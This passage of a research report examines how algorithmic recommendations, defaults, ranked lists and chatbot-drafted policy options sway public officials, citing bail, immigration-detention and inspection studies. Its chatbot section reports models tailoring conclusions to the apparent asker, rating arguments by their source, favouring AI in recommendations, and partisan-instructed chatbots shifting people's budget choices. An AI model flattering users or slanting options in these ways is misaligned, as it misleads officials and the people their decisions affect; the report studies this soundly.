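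If the blame account is right, judges should respond less to a recommendation when their decisions never reach the public, or when its source could not plausibly take the blame. An equal response in either case would count against the account. Judges should also follow recommendations more closely when public scrutiny increases, and there is some evidence on this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of judges facing competitive partisan elections, reports that they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote and went back to normal soon after it. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The blame account predicts this increase, but judges who simply wanted to look tough would have behaved the same way. Recommendations to release would provide a better test, because a wish to look tough could not explain why judges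 followed those more closely before an election.

### Immigration detention and miscalculated sentences

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to rate arrested migrants for flight risk and danger to the public. In June 2017, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release, so it could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent of all decisions. Officers followed recommendations to detain almost as often as before. When they ordered a release against the tool's recommendation, supervisors overruled them more often than in the past.

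Releases halved, but removing the recommendation may not have been the only cause. Albright points out that ICE changed the tool's risk predictions at the same time, so nobody can separate the two effects. Unlike judges, ICE officers also answer to supervisors, so an officer could reasonably have read the change as an instruction from management.

Before the change, the ICE officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release people but almost never overrode recommendations to detain them. Fear of blame could explain this difference, and so could an agency culture that favours detention. Either way, an agency can't assume that officials will follow a recommendation for leniency as often as one for severity.

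A study of sentencing guidelines comes closer to automation bias as defined here, because the advice was demonstrably wrong. Guidelines give judges a recommended sentence that someone calculates from the offence and the defendant's record. People sometimes make arithmetical mistakes, which anyone could find by repeating the calculation. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl (2012) used those mistakes as a natural experiment, since they change the recommended sentence without changing anything about the crime. According to Albright, recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low affected the sentences, with other characteristics of the case held constant.

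Such mistakes are not quite as good as random assignment, because they may be more frequent in complicated cases, which judges might have sentenced differently anyway. Albright treats the result as an effect of the recommendation itself, while *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), lists it as evidence of anchoring. A judge who stays close to a wrong number because it came first would give the same sentence as one who follows it to avoid criticism.

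### Defaults

Field evidence on defaults in public bodies is limited. Allegheny County and Spain's VioGén system both use them, but neither provides a comparison between officials who had the default and officials who saw the same score or recommendation without it.

Kentucky later went further than a recommendation with Administrative Release, a programme it ran between 2013 and 2017 in which eligible defendants left jail automatically. Judges had previously made the bail decision for everyone arrested (Albright, 2025). The programme is the nearest thing to a field test of a default, but it replaced the judge's decision, whereas the effect of a true default depends on how often officials change it.

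A default probably influences officials at least as much as a recommendation, because it includes one. It also takes effect if the official does nothing, whereas judges in Kentucky had to respond by phone whether they accepted or rejected the recommendation. How much this difference adds to a default's influence in a public office is unknown.

### Why other research finds modest effects

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI decision aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they see no sign that judges over-rely on these tools. They base this partly on the Dane County trial, which found no significant change in judges' errors, and partly on the many overrides reported in several studies, including Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's. Their work is a synthesis, not a systematic review, and it cites neither Albright's study of recommendations nor Hausman's.

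A meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies and found that risk assessment tools reduced incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If 30 percent of people would otherwise have gone to jail, that ratio lowers the share to about 21 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the meta-analysis but call the reduction small, which understates it. A better objection to the finding is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

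Evidence from Kentucky also supports the sceptics. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) used more than a million criminal cases to study the same law. She found a significant change in the bail that judges set but only a small increase in the number of people released, and both changes eroded as judges returned to their old habits. According to The Intercept (2020), releases without money bail initially rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that rise had disappeared by the start of 2016. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac reported that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the tools.

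Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different outcomes. Albright counts the first bail decision in each case, and Stevenson also counts who left jail. Many defendants can pay bail, so dropping the payment doesn't change whether they get out. Kentucky's judges can also reconsider bail when a defendant hasn't paid within 24 hours, so some people whom the recommendation helped on the first day would have left soon afterwards anyway. The null result in Dane County likewise concerned judges' errors, not their agreement with the advice.

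Some of the remaining difference between the results arises because percentage changes can make modest effects look large. At Kentucky's cut-off, an increase of 30 to 40 percent amounted to between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Showing the assessment to judges in Dane County and Utah raised agreement by about 6 points. ICE's release rate fell by about 5 points, which halved it because so few people were released to begin with.

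A recommendation can affect decisions even when officials often override it. After the Kentucky law, judges released about 46 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, up from 31 percent, but they still rejected the recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered.

The Kentucky result is limited because the effect faded. Albright's data stop in June 2013, so the estimates cover the first two years. Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013 and started Administrative Release that year, and either change could have affected the later figures. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite later work by Stevenson and Doleac in which a sentencing tool in Virginia also lost influence over time. If protection from blame fully explained the effect, it should last as long as the recommendation does. Judges may have returned to their earlier practice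 because nobody reminded them, or because of the results they saw. Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases.

Those drawbacks don't show that the Kentucky judges had automation bias. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail and presumably expected some drawbacks. Whether a judge was wrong to follow its recommendation depends on how to weigh missed court dates against needless detention, which a risk score can't determine.

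### What each choice commits an agency to

An agency that shows only a score leaves that trade-off to each official. Officials will settle it differently, as judges in Kentucky and Virginia did, and families or defendants with the same score will get different treatment. The agency still has to set the cutoffs between labels. If it can't defend them, it should show the estimated probability and how often similar cases have had the predicted outcome.

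Adding a recommendation to a score means adopting a policy on which errors are worse, so someone with the authority to make that policy should set the cut-off. Kentucky's legislature did this in public, but ICE did not. Evans and Koulish (2020) were the first outsiders to obtain the algorithm behind ICE's risk assessment, and they concluded in *Manipulating Risk* that political preferences about enforcement drove its recommendations more than risk did. A court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) had to use case data to work out when the recommendations changed. It found that the tool stopped recommending release on bond in about February 2015, more than two years before it stopped recommending release. An agency should treat any change to a cut-off or to the list of possible recommendations as a change of policy, with a date, a stated reason and a named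 person responsible.

The agency also needs the same record to interpret its own statistics. Vice reports that ICE officers overrode nearly 22 percent of the tool's decisions in its first year and 7.6 percent after ICE changed the algorithm in 2014. A manager who didn't know about the change might have thought that officers had come to trust the tool or had stopped checking it.

A recommendation also determines which choice officials have to justify. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports figures from the department's inspector general showing that ICE released 3 percent of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The inspector general sampled 266 of those releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 71 percent of them. When the tool recommends only detention, an officer who wants to release someone always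 has to go against it and do the extra paperwork. An agency that wants to avoid this imbalance should either let the tool recommend both outcomes or require reasons for both.

An agency that lets its staff justify decisions by citing a recommendation also has to take the blame when those decisions turn out badly. Kentucky's judges could say that the legislature was responsible. Officials who are disciplined for the result of following their agency's recommendation will learn to ignore later ones, at least those that recommend leniency.

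With a default, the agency is responsible for outcomes that officials may never have considered. It therefore needs to know how often the preselected option is wrong in cases nobody opened. To find out, it has to draw a random sample of those cases and have someone decide each one from scratch. The software should record whether the official looked at the file, because otherwise an untouched default and a considered agreement look the same in the records. The preselected option should be the one whose errors are easier to notice and reverse. A default that closes a case is dangerous because a family that needed help may never come to the agency's attention again.

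Because little is known about defaults in public offices, an agency that wants one should first test it against the plain recommendation. It can show every official the same score and the same recommended action, and preselect that action in a random half of cases. If officials follow the recommendation equally often in both halves, the default does little more than save a click. If they follow it more often with the default, the agency still has to check whether those additional decisions are correct. One measurement soon after the launch is not enough, because the influence of Kentucky's recommendation had faded by more than half within five years.

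## Showing options in ranked order

Some tools sort cases or options from highest to lowest and leave the choice to the official, without recommending or preselecting an action. For example, a tool may rank restaurants for an inspections office or applicants for a hiring panel. The order can still change the outcome, because people tend to start at the top and stop when they have found enough or run out of time. They may also judge each item against the ones they have just read.

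A cut-off has a stronger effect than ranking alone. If the software shows only the top 20 cases, officials never consider the rest. An official with the full list can still open the second page, but one who receives only 20 cases may not know there are more.

### Why only a random order isolates the effect of position

On most ranked lists, people choose the first item more often than the tenth. If the ranking is good, they should, because the first item is better or more urgent. The difference therefore has two parts:

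difference in choices = effect of quality + effect of position.

An analyst can adjust for the aspects of quality that the agency has recorded, but the ranking may reflect others. Random order solves this problem because each item is equally likely to appear in any position. Quality then averages out across positions, and any remaining difference comes from position.

*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) uses data from an experiment by the travel site Expedia covering 166,036 hotel searches. In about two thirds of the searches, users saw hotels in Expedia's order of relevance, and in the rest they saw them in random order. On the random lists, a hotel in the first five positions was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than a similar hotel in position 21 or below. The advantage was 2.7 points for positions 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for positions 16 to 20. These differences are large,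 given that the average user saw 27 hotels and clicked on about one.

Once a user had clicked on a hotel in a random list, its position made no detectable difference to whether the user booked it. This suggests that position changes only which options people look at, not how they judge an option after looking at it. On Expedia's own list, users who clicked on higher-ranked hotels were more likely to book them, so an analyst without the random lists might have concluded that position affects judgment too.

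People may start at the top because going further down takes effort, or because they assume the best options come first. Ursu could partly separate these reasons because Expedia reserved a few positions for advertisements promoting unnamed discounted hotels. An advertisement in fifth place pushed the next hotel down to sixth without changing its rank among the hotels. Users clicked less on hotels pushed down this way, so effort matters even when people have no new reason to think an option is worse.

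An official who knows that a tool has sorted her list by risk has good reason to start at the top. She can also reasonably stop early if the ranking is accurate and the remaining cases are minor. She makes a mistake if she neglects a case whose lower position doesn't reflect a real difference in risk, or if she stops sooner than the ranking's accuracy justifies.

### Experts reading a list

Expertise doesn't remove the effect. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, emails a list of new economics papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. Until 2015, papers appeared in the order they cleared administrative checks, which was effectively unrelated to their quality. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues found that although the average list had only 20 papers, the first paper got 33 percent more views, about 30 percent more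 downloads and 27 percent more citations.

Views and downloads fell somewhat with each position, as they would if subscribers read down the list until they found enough papers. But the first paper had a distinct advantage, and the last one also got more views and downloads than its position would predict. Feenberg and colleagues think that busy readers skim the list and notice the most prominent positions. They found some evidence that the first paper's advantage was larger on longer lists and smaller in summer, when subscribers may have more time.

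Citations rose by about as much as downloads, as one would expect if position affected which papers economists read but not what they thought of them. This fits the Expedia result. It also shows that a small, accidental difference in order can affect decisions experts make months later.

### When earlier choices determine the order

An agency may train its ranking on its officials' past choices, such as which applicants they shortlisted. The ranking then influences the choices used to train the next ranking. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with people in a loop of this kind. For the human data, it re-analyses Music Lab, a pair of online experiments that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006.

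Participants in Music Lab could listen to and download 48 unfamiliar songs, and on average they sampled fewer than four. In each experiment, eight separate groups saw how often their earlier members had downloaded each song, and a ninth group saw no counts. The first experiment displayed the songs in a random grid. In the second, the groups with counts saw a list sorted by downloads.

| How well each predicted a song's popularity among participants who saw counts (correlation) | Random grid | Sorted list |
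|---|---|---|
| Choices of the first 30 participants in the group | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Choices of people who saw no counts | 0.74 | 0.56 |

In the grid, a song's popularity depended mostly on how much it appealed to people choosing independently, while in the sorted list it depended more on what the first 30 people happened to like.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because sorting the songs also made their popularity more noticeable. But in the second experiment, the group without counts saw the list in random order and still strongly favoured the early positions. Position therefore probably explains part of the difference. Hashemi and colleagues propose a cleaner test that puts the least popular songs first. A preference for early positions would then favour different songs from a preference for popular ones.

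The early advantage weakened over time. In 15 of the 16 groups with counts, choices in the second half were closer to the songs' independent appeal than choices in the first half. That correction required people to sample songs lower on the list. Officials who never see cases below a cut-off can't discover whether the ranking placed any of those cases too low.

### A small effect with two options

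Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found that order had much less influence on people. Each of 30 participants recruited online made 50 choices between two products. They were 4 percentage points more likely to choose a product if they viewed it first, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that order has no effect. Participants preferred the cheaper product by 9.4 points, which was also not significant, so the study was too small to detect moderate effects. The mechanism in the larger experiments also had little chance to operate, because people can easily look at both options when there are only two, and there is no cut-off. The result does support the narrower claim that order matters less when people examine every option. Even this may vary by setting, since Cherep and colleagues cite another experiment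 in which the first of two items had an advantage of around 30 percent.

### Anchoring on a number

Ranked lists often display a score beside each item, which can act as an anchor. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) asked German legal professionals to sentence a shoplifter in an invented case after rolling loaded dice. The average sentence was about eight months among those who rolled a total of 9 and about five months among those who rolled a 3. This is anchoring in the strict sense, because the dice had nothing to do with the case.

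The few dozen participants were not deciding a real person's sentence, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The study of miscalculated sentencing guidelines is closer to ordinary court work, but the wrong numbers looked like official recommendations. Neither study shows how far a judge would move towards an informative risk score.

*The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices with an AI Teammate*, by Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, reports anchoring in a search task with AI help. Its 397 online participants turned two dials with 24 settings each, looking for the best of 576 combinations. They could learn a combination's value only by trying it. Each person did two tasks alone and then two in which a simple AI helper controlled one dial. Half of the participants saw the best possible value, which the paper calls the anchor.

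People tried about 30 combinations over two tasks with the helper, compared with 43 when alone, and scored about 3 percent lower. Those who knew the best possible value tried about 6 fewer combinations with the helper, and the others about 19 fewer. Everyone worked alone first, so boredom or practice may explain some of the decline, but by far the largest drop came when the helper was introduced.

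The experiment is better evidence about stopping early than about anchoring as defined here. The number was true and useful, because it showed people how much they could still gain by searching. It did not clearly help them choose better, since the scores of those who saw it also fell when the helper took over. The experiment had no ranked list, so it can't show how an ordering affects a search. It does suggest that people search less when they expect a machine to do part of the work, and that the information on the screen affects the size of that drop.

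### Evidence from public bodies

No published experiment appears to have randomised the order of a machine-ranked list for public officials and measured whom or what they chose, whether the list was for hiring, procurement, inspections or grants. The closest evidence is about inspections, but it concerns different questions.

Chicago's public health department uses a predictive model to schedule restaurant inspections so that inspectors find critical violations of the food code sooner. In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) measured the average time it took to find such a violation and concluded that the model treated inspections unequally. Even if inspectors eventually reach every restaurant, a low rank delays the inspection, and people keep eating at a restaurant with an undiscovered violation in the meantime. The study examined the schedule that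 the model produced, not how inspectors react to seeing a list.

*How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) compared the restaurants Boston inspectors chose themselves with those chosen by two algorithms. One algorithm used each restaurant's average number of past violations, and the other was a more complex model. Both predicted violations well, but inspectors often overrode them, partly to serve the department's other aims, and the better predictions did not lead to better decisions. The order of a list has little influence on officials who don't work from it, so an agency's first problem may be that officials rely on the list too little.

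Order can also affect how officials judge each case. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, an analysis of thousands of food-safety inspections, found that inspectors cite more violations after visiting a worse establishment. Those inspections followed ordinary schedules, not an order set by an AI tool. If a tool ranked restaurants from worst to best, inspectors following the list would visit the worst ones in succession and might judge them more harshly than they would in a mixed order. An agency that retrained the tool on those inspection results would then carry that harshness into later rankings.

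The tendency to start at the top and stop early probably carries over to public offices, because it depends on limited time and officials are often short of it. The sizes of the effects do not carry over. A hotel guest needs only one room, but a hiring panel may have to score every applicant against the same criteria, which would weaken the effect of position. Officials may also have to justify their choices to the people they turn down. But an official has more reason than an NBER subscriber to believe that the order means something, which could strengthen the effect.

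### One hundred complaints and twenty inspections

A cut-off can determine who gets help even if officials treat every case on their list with equal care. For example, a hypothetical housing department receives 100 complaints from tenants but can inspect only 20 homes. Thirty of the homes have a serious hazard. The department can use ranking A, which gives more weight to the landlord's past violations, or ranking B, which gives more weight to the wording of the complaint.

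| Complaints | Number | Homes with a serious hazard |
|---|---|---|
| In the top 20 of both rankings | 14 | 9 |
| In the top 20 of ranking A only | 6 | 3 |
| In the top 20 of ranking B only | 6 | 3 |
| In neither top 20 | 74 | 15 |

Either ranking leads inspectors to 12 hazards in 20 visits, so by that measure they are equally accurate, but they leave different tenants without a visit. Ranking A may miss tenants whose landlord is new to the city and has no record, while Ranking B may miss tenants who write briefly or in a second language. For 12 households, whether an inspector visits depends entirely on which ranking someone chose, and six of them live with a serious hazard.

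The inspectors would not notice any of this, because both lists look reasonable, and Kendall's tau might not reveal it either. The department should therefore compare the two top-20 groups directly and check who is left out of each.

### Random order among near-ties

The simplest remedy is to ignore tiny differences in score. Suppose a tool puts one home's risk at 41 percent and another's at 39. The department would need about 9,400 past cases at each score to have an 80 percent chance of confirming that difference at the usual significance level. Few departments have that many, so the order of these two homes is close to arbitrary.

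An agency can identify near-ties by retraining the model many times on random samples of its past cases and recording how often each current case reaches the top 20. Near-ties are the cases that reach it only sometimes, rather than almost every time. This method captures only uncertainty from the training data. Comparing models that use different information, as in the housing example, can reveal more.

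The department could inspect the 14 homes the rankings agree on and choose the other six by lottery from the 12 disputed ones. The table shows how many hazards the department would find on average under this and other rules.

| How the department fills its 20 places | Hazards found on average |
|---|---|
| The top 20 of either ranking | 12 |
| The 14 agreed homes, and 6 by lottery from the disputed 12 | 12 |
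| All 20 by lottery from the 26 homes in either top 20 | 11.5 |
| The 14 agreed homes, 4 by lottery from the disputed 12, and 2 at random from the other 74 | 11.4 |
| All 20 at random from the 100 complaints | 6 |

The lottery among the disputed homes gives all 12 households the same chance of inspection. It also finds as many hazards as either ranking, because the disputed homes are equally risky under both rankings. If ranking A's six homes had contained five hazards and ranking B's only one, the lottery would have found 12 on average and ranking A would have found 14. A lottery is therefore suitable only for cases that the agency cannot tell apart. The agency should also keep a record of each draw, so that it can show a tenant why her home was not inspected.

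In a VoxEU summary of their research, Feenberg and colleagues suggest randomising the order of presentation, or choosing an order that uses the effect of position to serve a policymaker's aims. Since September 2015, the NBER has randomised the order of papers in each subscriber's announcement, which spreads the advantage of being listed first across the papers. If only one official reads a randomised list, one option still gets the advantage, and chance decides which. In a panel of five, each member can get a different order, and much of the effect will cancel out when the panel averages its scores.

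### Bands

Bands replace exact ranks with a few groups, such as "inspect first", "inspect if capacity allows" and "no inspection planned". They avoid suggesting that the 19th case is worse than the 20th when the tool cannot distinguish between them. In the housing example, the 14 agreed homes would form the top band and the 12 disputed ones the middle band.

Grouping options into bands moves the problem to the boundaries between them, as the "low" and "moderate" labels did in Kentucky. An agency should put the boundaries where scores have natural gaps, if there are any, and avoid bands so broad that they hide real differences. It also needs a rule for choosing within a band that contains more options than it has capacity left for, because otherwise officials will start at the top of the band and recreate the ranking. The lottery for six places could be that rule here.

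### Showing what was cut

Officials need to know what the tool left out, because neither bands nor lotteries help them find a serious case ranked far down the list. The screen can show that it lists 20 of 100 complaints, give the reason for the cut-off, and let officials search and open the rest. It can also display the cases just below the cut-off beside those just above it.

Access alone probably won't achieve much. The Expedia users could scroll down, but few clicked on the lower hotels. An official with no time left at the end of her list will not open an 80-case appendix. Reserving places works better, because it guarantees that someone looks. In the housing example, giving two of the 20 places to homes from neither top 20 means finding about 0.6 fewer hazards per hundred complaints. In return, the department learns how many hazards it is missing. After 50 rounds it would have inspected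 100 such homes, enough to estimate the share with a serious hazard to within about 8 percentage points. These inspections also supply data about such homes that the model would otherwise never receive.

The remedies work best together, and the right mix depends on the agency's problem. Lotteries help when many cases nearly tie at the cut-off, reserved places help when the agency fears missing unusual cases, and bands help when staff read too much into exact ranks. If the agency also shuffles the order within each band for every official, it can measure the effect of position at no extra cost. To do this, it compares how often officials open or choose the same kind of case when it appears first and when it appears last.

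## Using chatbots to draft policy options

An official who asks a chatbot for policy options may never consider the ones it leaves out. A ranking tool sorts existing cases, so she can ask to see the rest of the list, but a chatbot writes the options itself and has no longer list to show her. Chatbots run on large language models, which generate text from patterns in their training data. She can get different options by rewording her request or sending it to another model.

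Tests on models can show that the models' lists of policy options are biased or unstable, but only experiments on officials can show whether this changes what officials choose.

### Who uses chatbots for policy work

The clearest evidence comes from politicians describing their own habits. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unsorted ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times. Yet when AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* (2026) reports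 both statements.

German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool, which he did not name, on a planned pension law and that its suggestions astonished him, "even down to specific wording". *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy* (Tavares, 2025) reports that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, has said he uses ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on policy. In Britain, New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle had put to ChatGPT as technology secretary. In one, he asked why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI. He was asking for an explanation, but explaining a problem usually suggests some remedies and not others. The government rejected later requests for more prompts as "vexatious".

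Redbox, a chatbot built for the British civil service, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, before the government began to replace it with commercial products that autumn. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* describes a demonstration in which Redbox analysed problems with the National Grid and summarised a regulator's ideas for solving them. Singapore's officials have Ideathon, a tool for generating ideas that lets them set how creative the answers should be. Legislative staff at the North Dakota Legislative Council began using AI to help summarise bills in October 2025, according to *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026). These examples don't show how often officials ask a chatbot for a list of options or adopt one of them.

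The American tariffs of April 2025 are a suspected case of officials using a chatbot to draft policy. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced the published rates, and several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked them how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls the case unprovable. Like an agreement rate, a match between a chatbot's output and a decision doesn't show that the output influenced the decision, because officials looking for a simple formula could have reached this one unaided. Proof would require the prompts or a statement from someone involved.

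### Telling the model who is asking

Real prompts are hard to get, so AlgorithmWatch wrote the kind it expected officials to use. Guidance for officials often recommends adding context, such as which minister a briefing is for. The testers varied this context, sent the prompts to models automatically, and compared the answers.

In one test, a policy analyst preparing for a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation asked the model to reply to two emails from politicians' offices. Each reply had to state whether strong regulation or opposition to it had better support overall, and with how much confidence. Both emails said that the sender wanted to be evidence-based and to acknowledge uncertainties.

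| | First email | Second email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD | Office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU |
| Subject | AI regulation and competition | AI regulation and innovation |
| Stated worry | Without robust rules, dominant firms will entrench their power | Sweeping rules will favour firms that can afford lawyers |
| Position with better support, according to the reply | Strong regulation | Caution about sweeping regulation |
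| Confidence | Medium | Medium |

The same evidence cannot favour both positions. The model's instructions were to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, which invites some tailoring, but also to answer the empirical question as best it could.

AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* of the research says that changing a detail such as a minister's name sometimes reversed the position that chatbots presented as best supported. In the published example, the subject and the stated worry changed along with the name, so the effect of the name alone is unclear. The worry may well have mattered more, since models tend to adjust their answers to what the user seems to want (sycophancy). A tester could separate the two effects by pairing each name with each worry and sending the four resulting emails in separate conversations. The example also includes only one pair of replies and no model name. AlgorithmWatch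 reports that similar changes sometimes had no such effect, and it does not claim to know how often reversals happen.

### Changing who made the argument

Officials also use chatbots to assess proposals from outside groups. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate a short argument for nuclear power in Switzerland from 0 to 1. The argument scored 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that such a stance was "highly implausible" from that source. A human reader might instead conclude that an argument must be strong if it persuaded an opponent.

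Michele Loi, who co-wrote AlgorithmWatch's report, ran 26 automated conversations of this kind, 15 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 with GPT-4o. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports that the ratings did not change in eight of them. In one of the others, an argument about AI and national security scored 0.35 when attributed to a hackers' association and 0.78 when attributed to Germany's federal information security office. The direction of the change was also hard to predict. An argument for loosening Germany's limit on public debt scored 0.10 higher when the prompt attributed it to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal restraint.

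Some of this movement may come from the conversation, because the model could usually see its earlier ratings. In two conversations with Claude Sonnet 4 about AI regulation, the ratings of one argument varied by 0.25 in one and 0.30 in the other. In a third, where the software deleted earlier answers before each new request, they varied by only 0.03. This evidence is weak, since it comes from a single conversation whose requests had a slightly different form, but it is a reason to start a new chat for each version of a question.

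Loi's larger follow-up obtained 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one evaluation tool, each in a separate request. On GPT-6 Sol, an argument about national security averaged 0.359 under CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 under College Republicans. An argument about civil rights averaged 0.742 and 0.721. The measure of interest is how much the gap between the sources changes with the text:

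(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.301.

The effect of the source depended on the argument. If the model had marked down everything from CODEPINK by a fixed amount, the result would have been zero. A plausible explanation is that some arguments don't match what people expect the source to say, though the study does not isolate this. On GPT-4o, every difference of this kind was smaller than 0.05, so a check on one model is weak evidence about another.

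Loi accepts that models should sometimes consider sources, since knowing who makes a claim can be a reason to believe it. But an official who asks how strong an argument is needs to know whether the answer is based on the reasoning or on who made the argument. Otherwise she may drop a good option because an unexpected group proposed it.

### Recommending AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, gave each of 11 models 100 requests for advice on investments, fields of study, careers and start-ups, with five wordings of each question. The requests asked for five recommendations in order, and none mentioned AI. In the latest version of the study, AI or machine learning appeared in 75.18 percent of the lists. When it appeared, it usually came first, with an average rank of 1.23. It was in nearly every list about study and start-ups, but in 41 percent of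 those about investments.

These figures alone do not establish a bias, because nobody knows how often AI belongs among the best options. The wording of the requests may also have raised the figures, since every request asked for the top, best or most promising options at that moment.

Salaries provide a firmer standard because the models' estimates can be compared with actual pay. The researchers matched 495 pairs of American jobs on occupation, state, industry and similar details. One job in each pair had an AI-related title, and those jobs paid 2.7 percent more. Changing only the title in the prompt to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2 percent, almost four times the real difference.

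The study includes no questions about public policy. But an official who asks a chatbot for the most promising ways to clear a backlog of permits is using wording similar to the study's, and may find an AI system at the top of the list. She should compare that option with hiring two more clerks before treating its rank as a reason to choose it.

### Different models, different readings

Before an official asks for options, she may ask a chatbot what an existing policy does. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, gave several models the Biden administration's rule on which countries could obtain advanced American AI. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all identified it as a national security policy. When given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity, compliance and audit provisions,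 while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control. For each policy in the study, Grok gave an average of more than 70 percent of its total score to a single theme. If a summary focused on export controls and left out the audit provisions, an official relying on it might not think of strengthening them.

The underlying paper, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), compares how six models score proposals on the same criteria, from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 scored the AI provisions of an American defence law 46 for safety and security. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored them 38.75 for national security and zero for both competition and civil rights.

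The paper shows that the models differ, but not which one is right. Its reference scores measure how closely a policy's language resembles each criterion, and do not distinguish a provision that imposes a duty from one that grants an exemption. They also tend to cluster in the middle of the scale, partly because of how the method represents text. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, had reference scores of 50 for competition and 39 for industrial policy. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 gave it 100 and almost 0, scores that a competition lawyer might well prefer.

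The article on vendors overstates how firmly the paper separates differences between models from the effects of prompt wording. It says that the pattern held across a further 883 documents, but the paper's comparison on those documents includes only two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The comparison used the same prompt, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds with other prompts, which the paper leaves to future work. The article also groups Kimi with Grok as a model with narrow readings, while the paper groups it with GPT-5.2 and Claude as a model with broader ones.

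### Whether officials choose differently

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 has given officials different chatbot-written lists of policy options and compared their choices, so the claim that slanted lists change official decisions is untested.

The closest experiment used members of the American public. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans online and asked them to divide a city's remaining budget among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They randomly assigned each participant a chatbot, based on GPT-3.5, that was instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants submitted an initial budget to the chatbot, discussed it in at least three messages and then made a final budget.

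Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and added 5.5 points to veterans' services. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and added 5.0 to education. Participants who noticed the bias seemed to be influenced just as much, although that comparison is only correlational.

These shifts were large for a short conversation, and they went against the participants' politics. The findings don't apply directly to a ministry, because the researchers told the chatbot to be partisan, the participants bore no responsibility for the budget, and no colleague reviewed their decisions. The four spending areas were also fixed, so the experiment could not show whether people overlook an option that the chatbot never mentions.

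Studies with public servants have measured other outcomes. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) randomly gave some staff an AI tool and scored the quality of their work on documents and data. A caseworker trial summarised in the Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* measured the accuracy of answers about benefits. De Silva (2026) has registered a trial in Sri Lanka, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, that gives officials an AI platform for finding evidence. Its main outcomes are attitudes, self-reported practice and use of the platform, so it will not show whether officials choose different policies.

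An agency could test the effect on considered options with a practice exercise. Every official gets the same brief. Some also get a chatbot's list that includes a certain workable option, some get the list without it, and some get no list. Then

effect of the omission = share who consider the option with the full list − share who consider it with the incomplete list.

The officials without a list show how many people think of the option unaided. If 40 percent of them think of it, but only 25 percent of those with the incomplete list do, then the list has made things worse by stopping some officials from searching.

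### A procedure for an option paper

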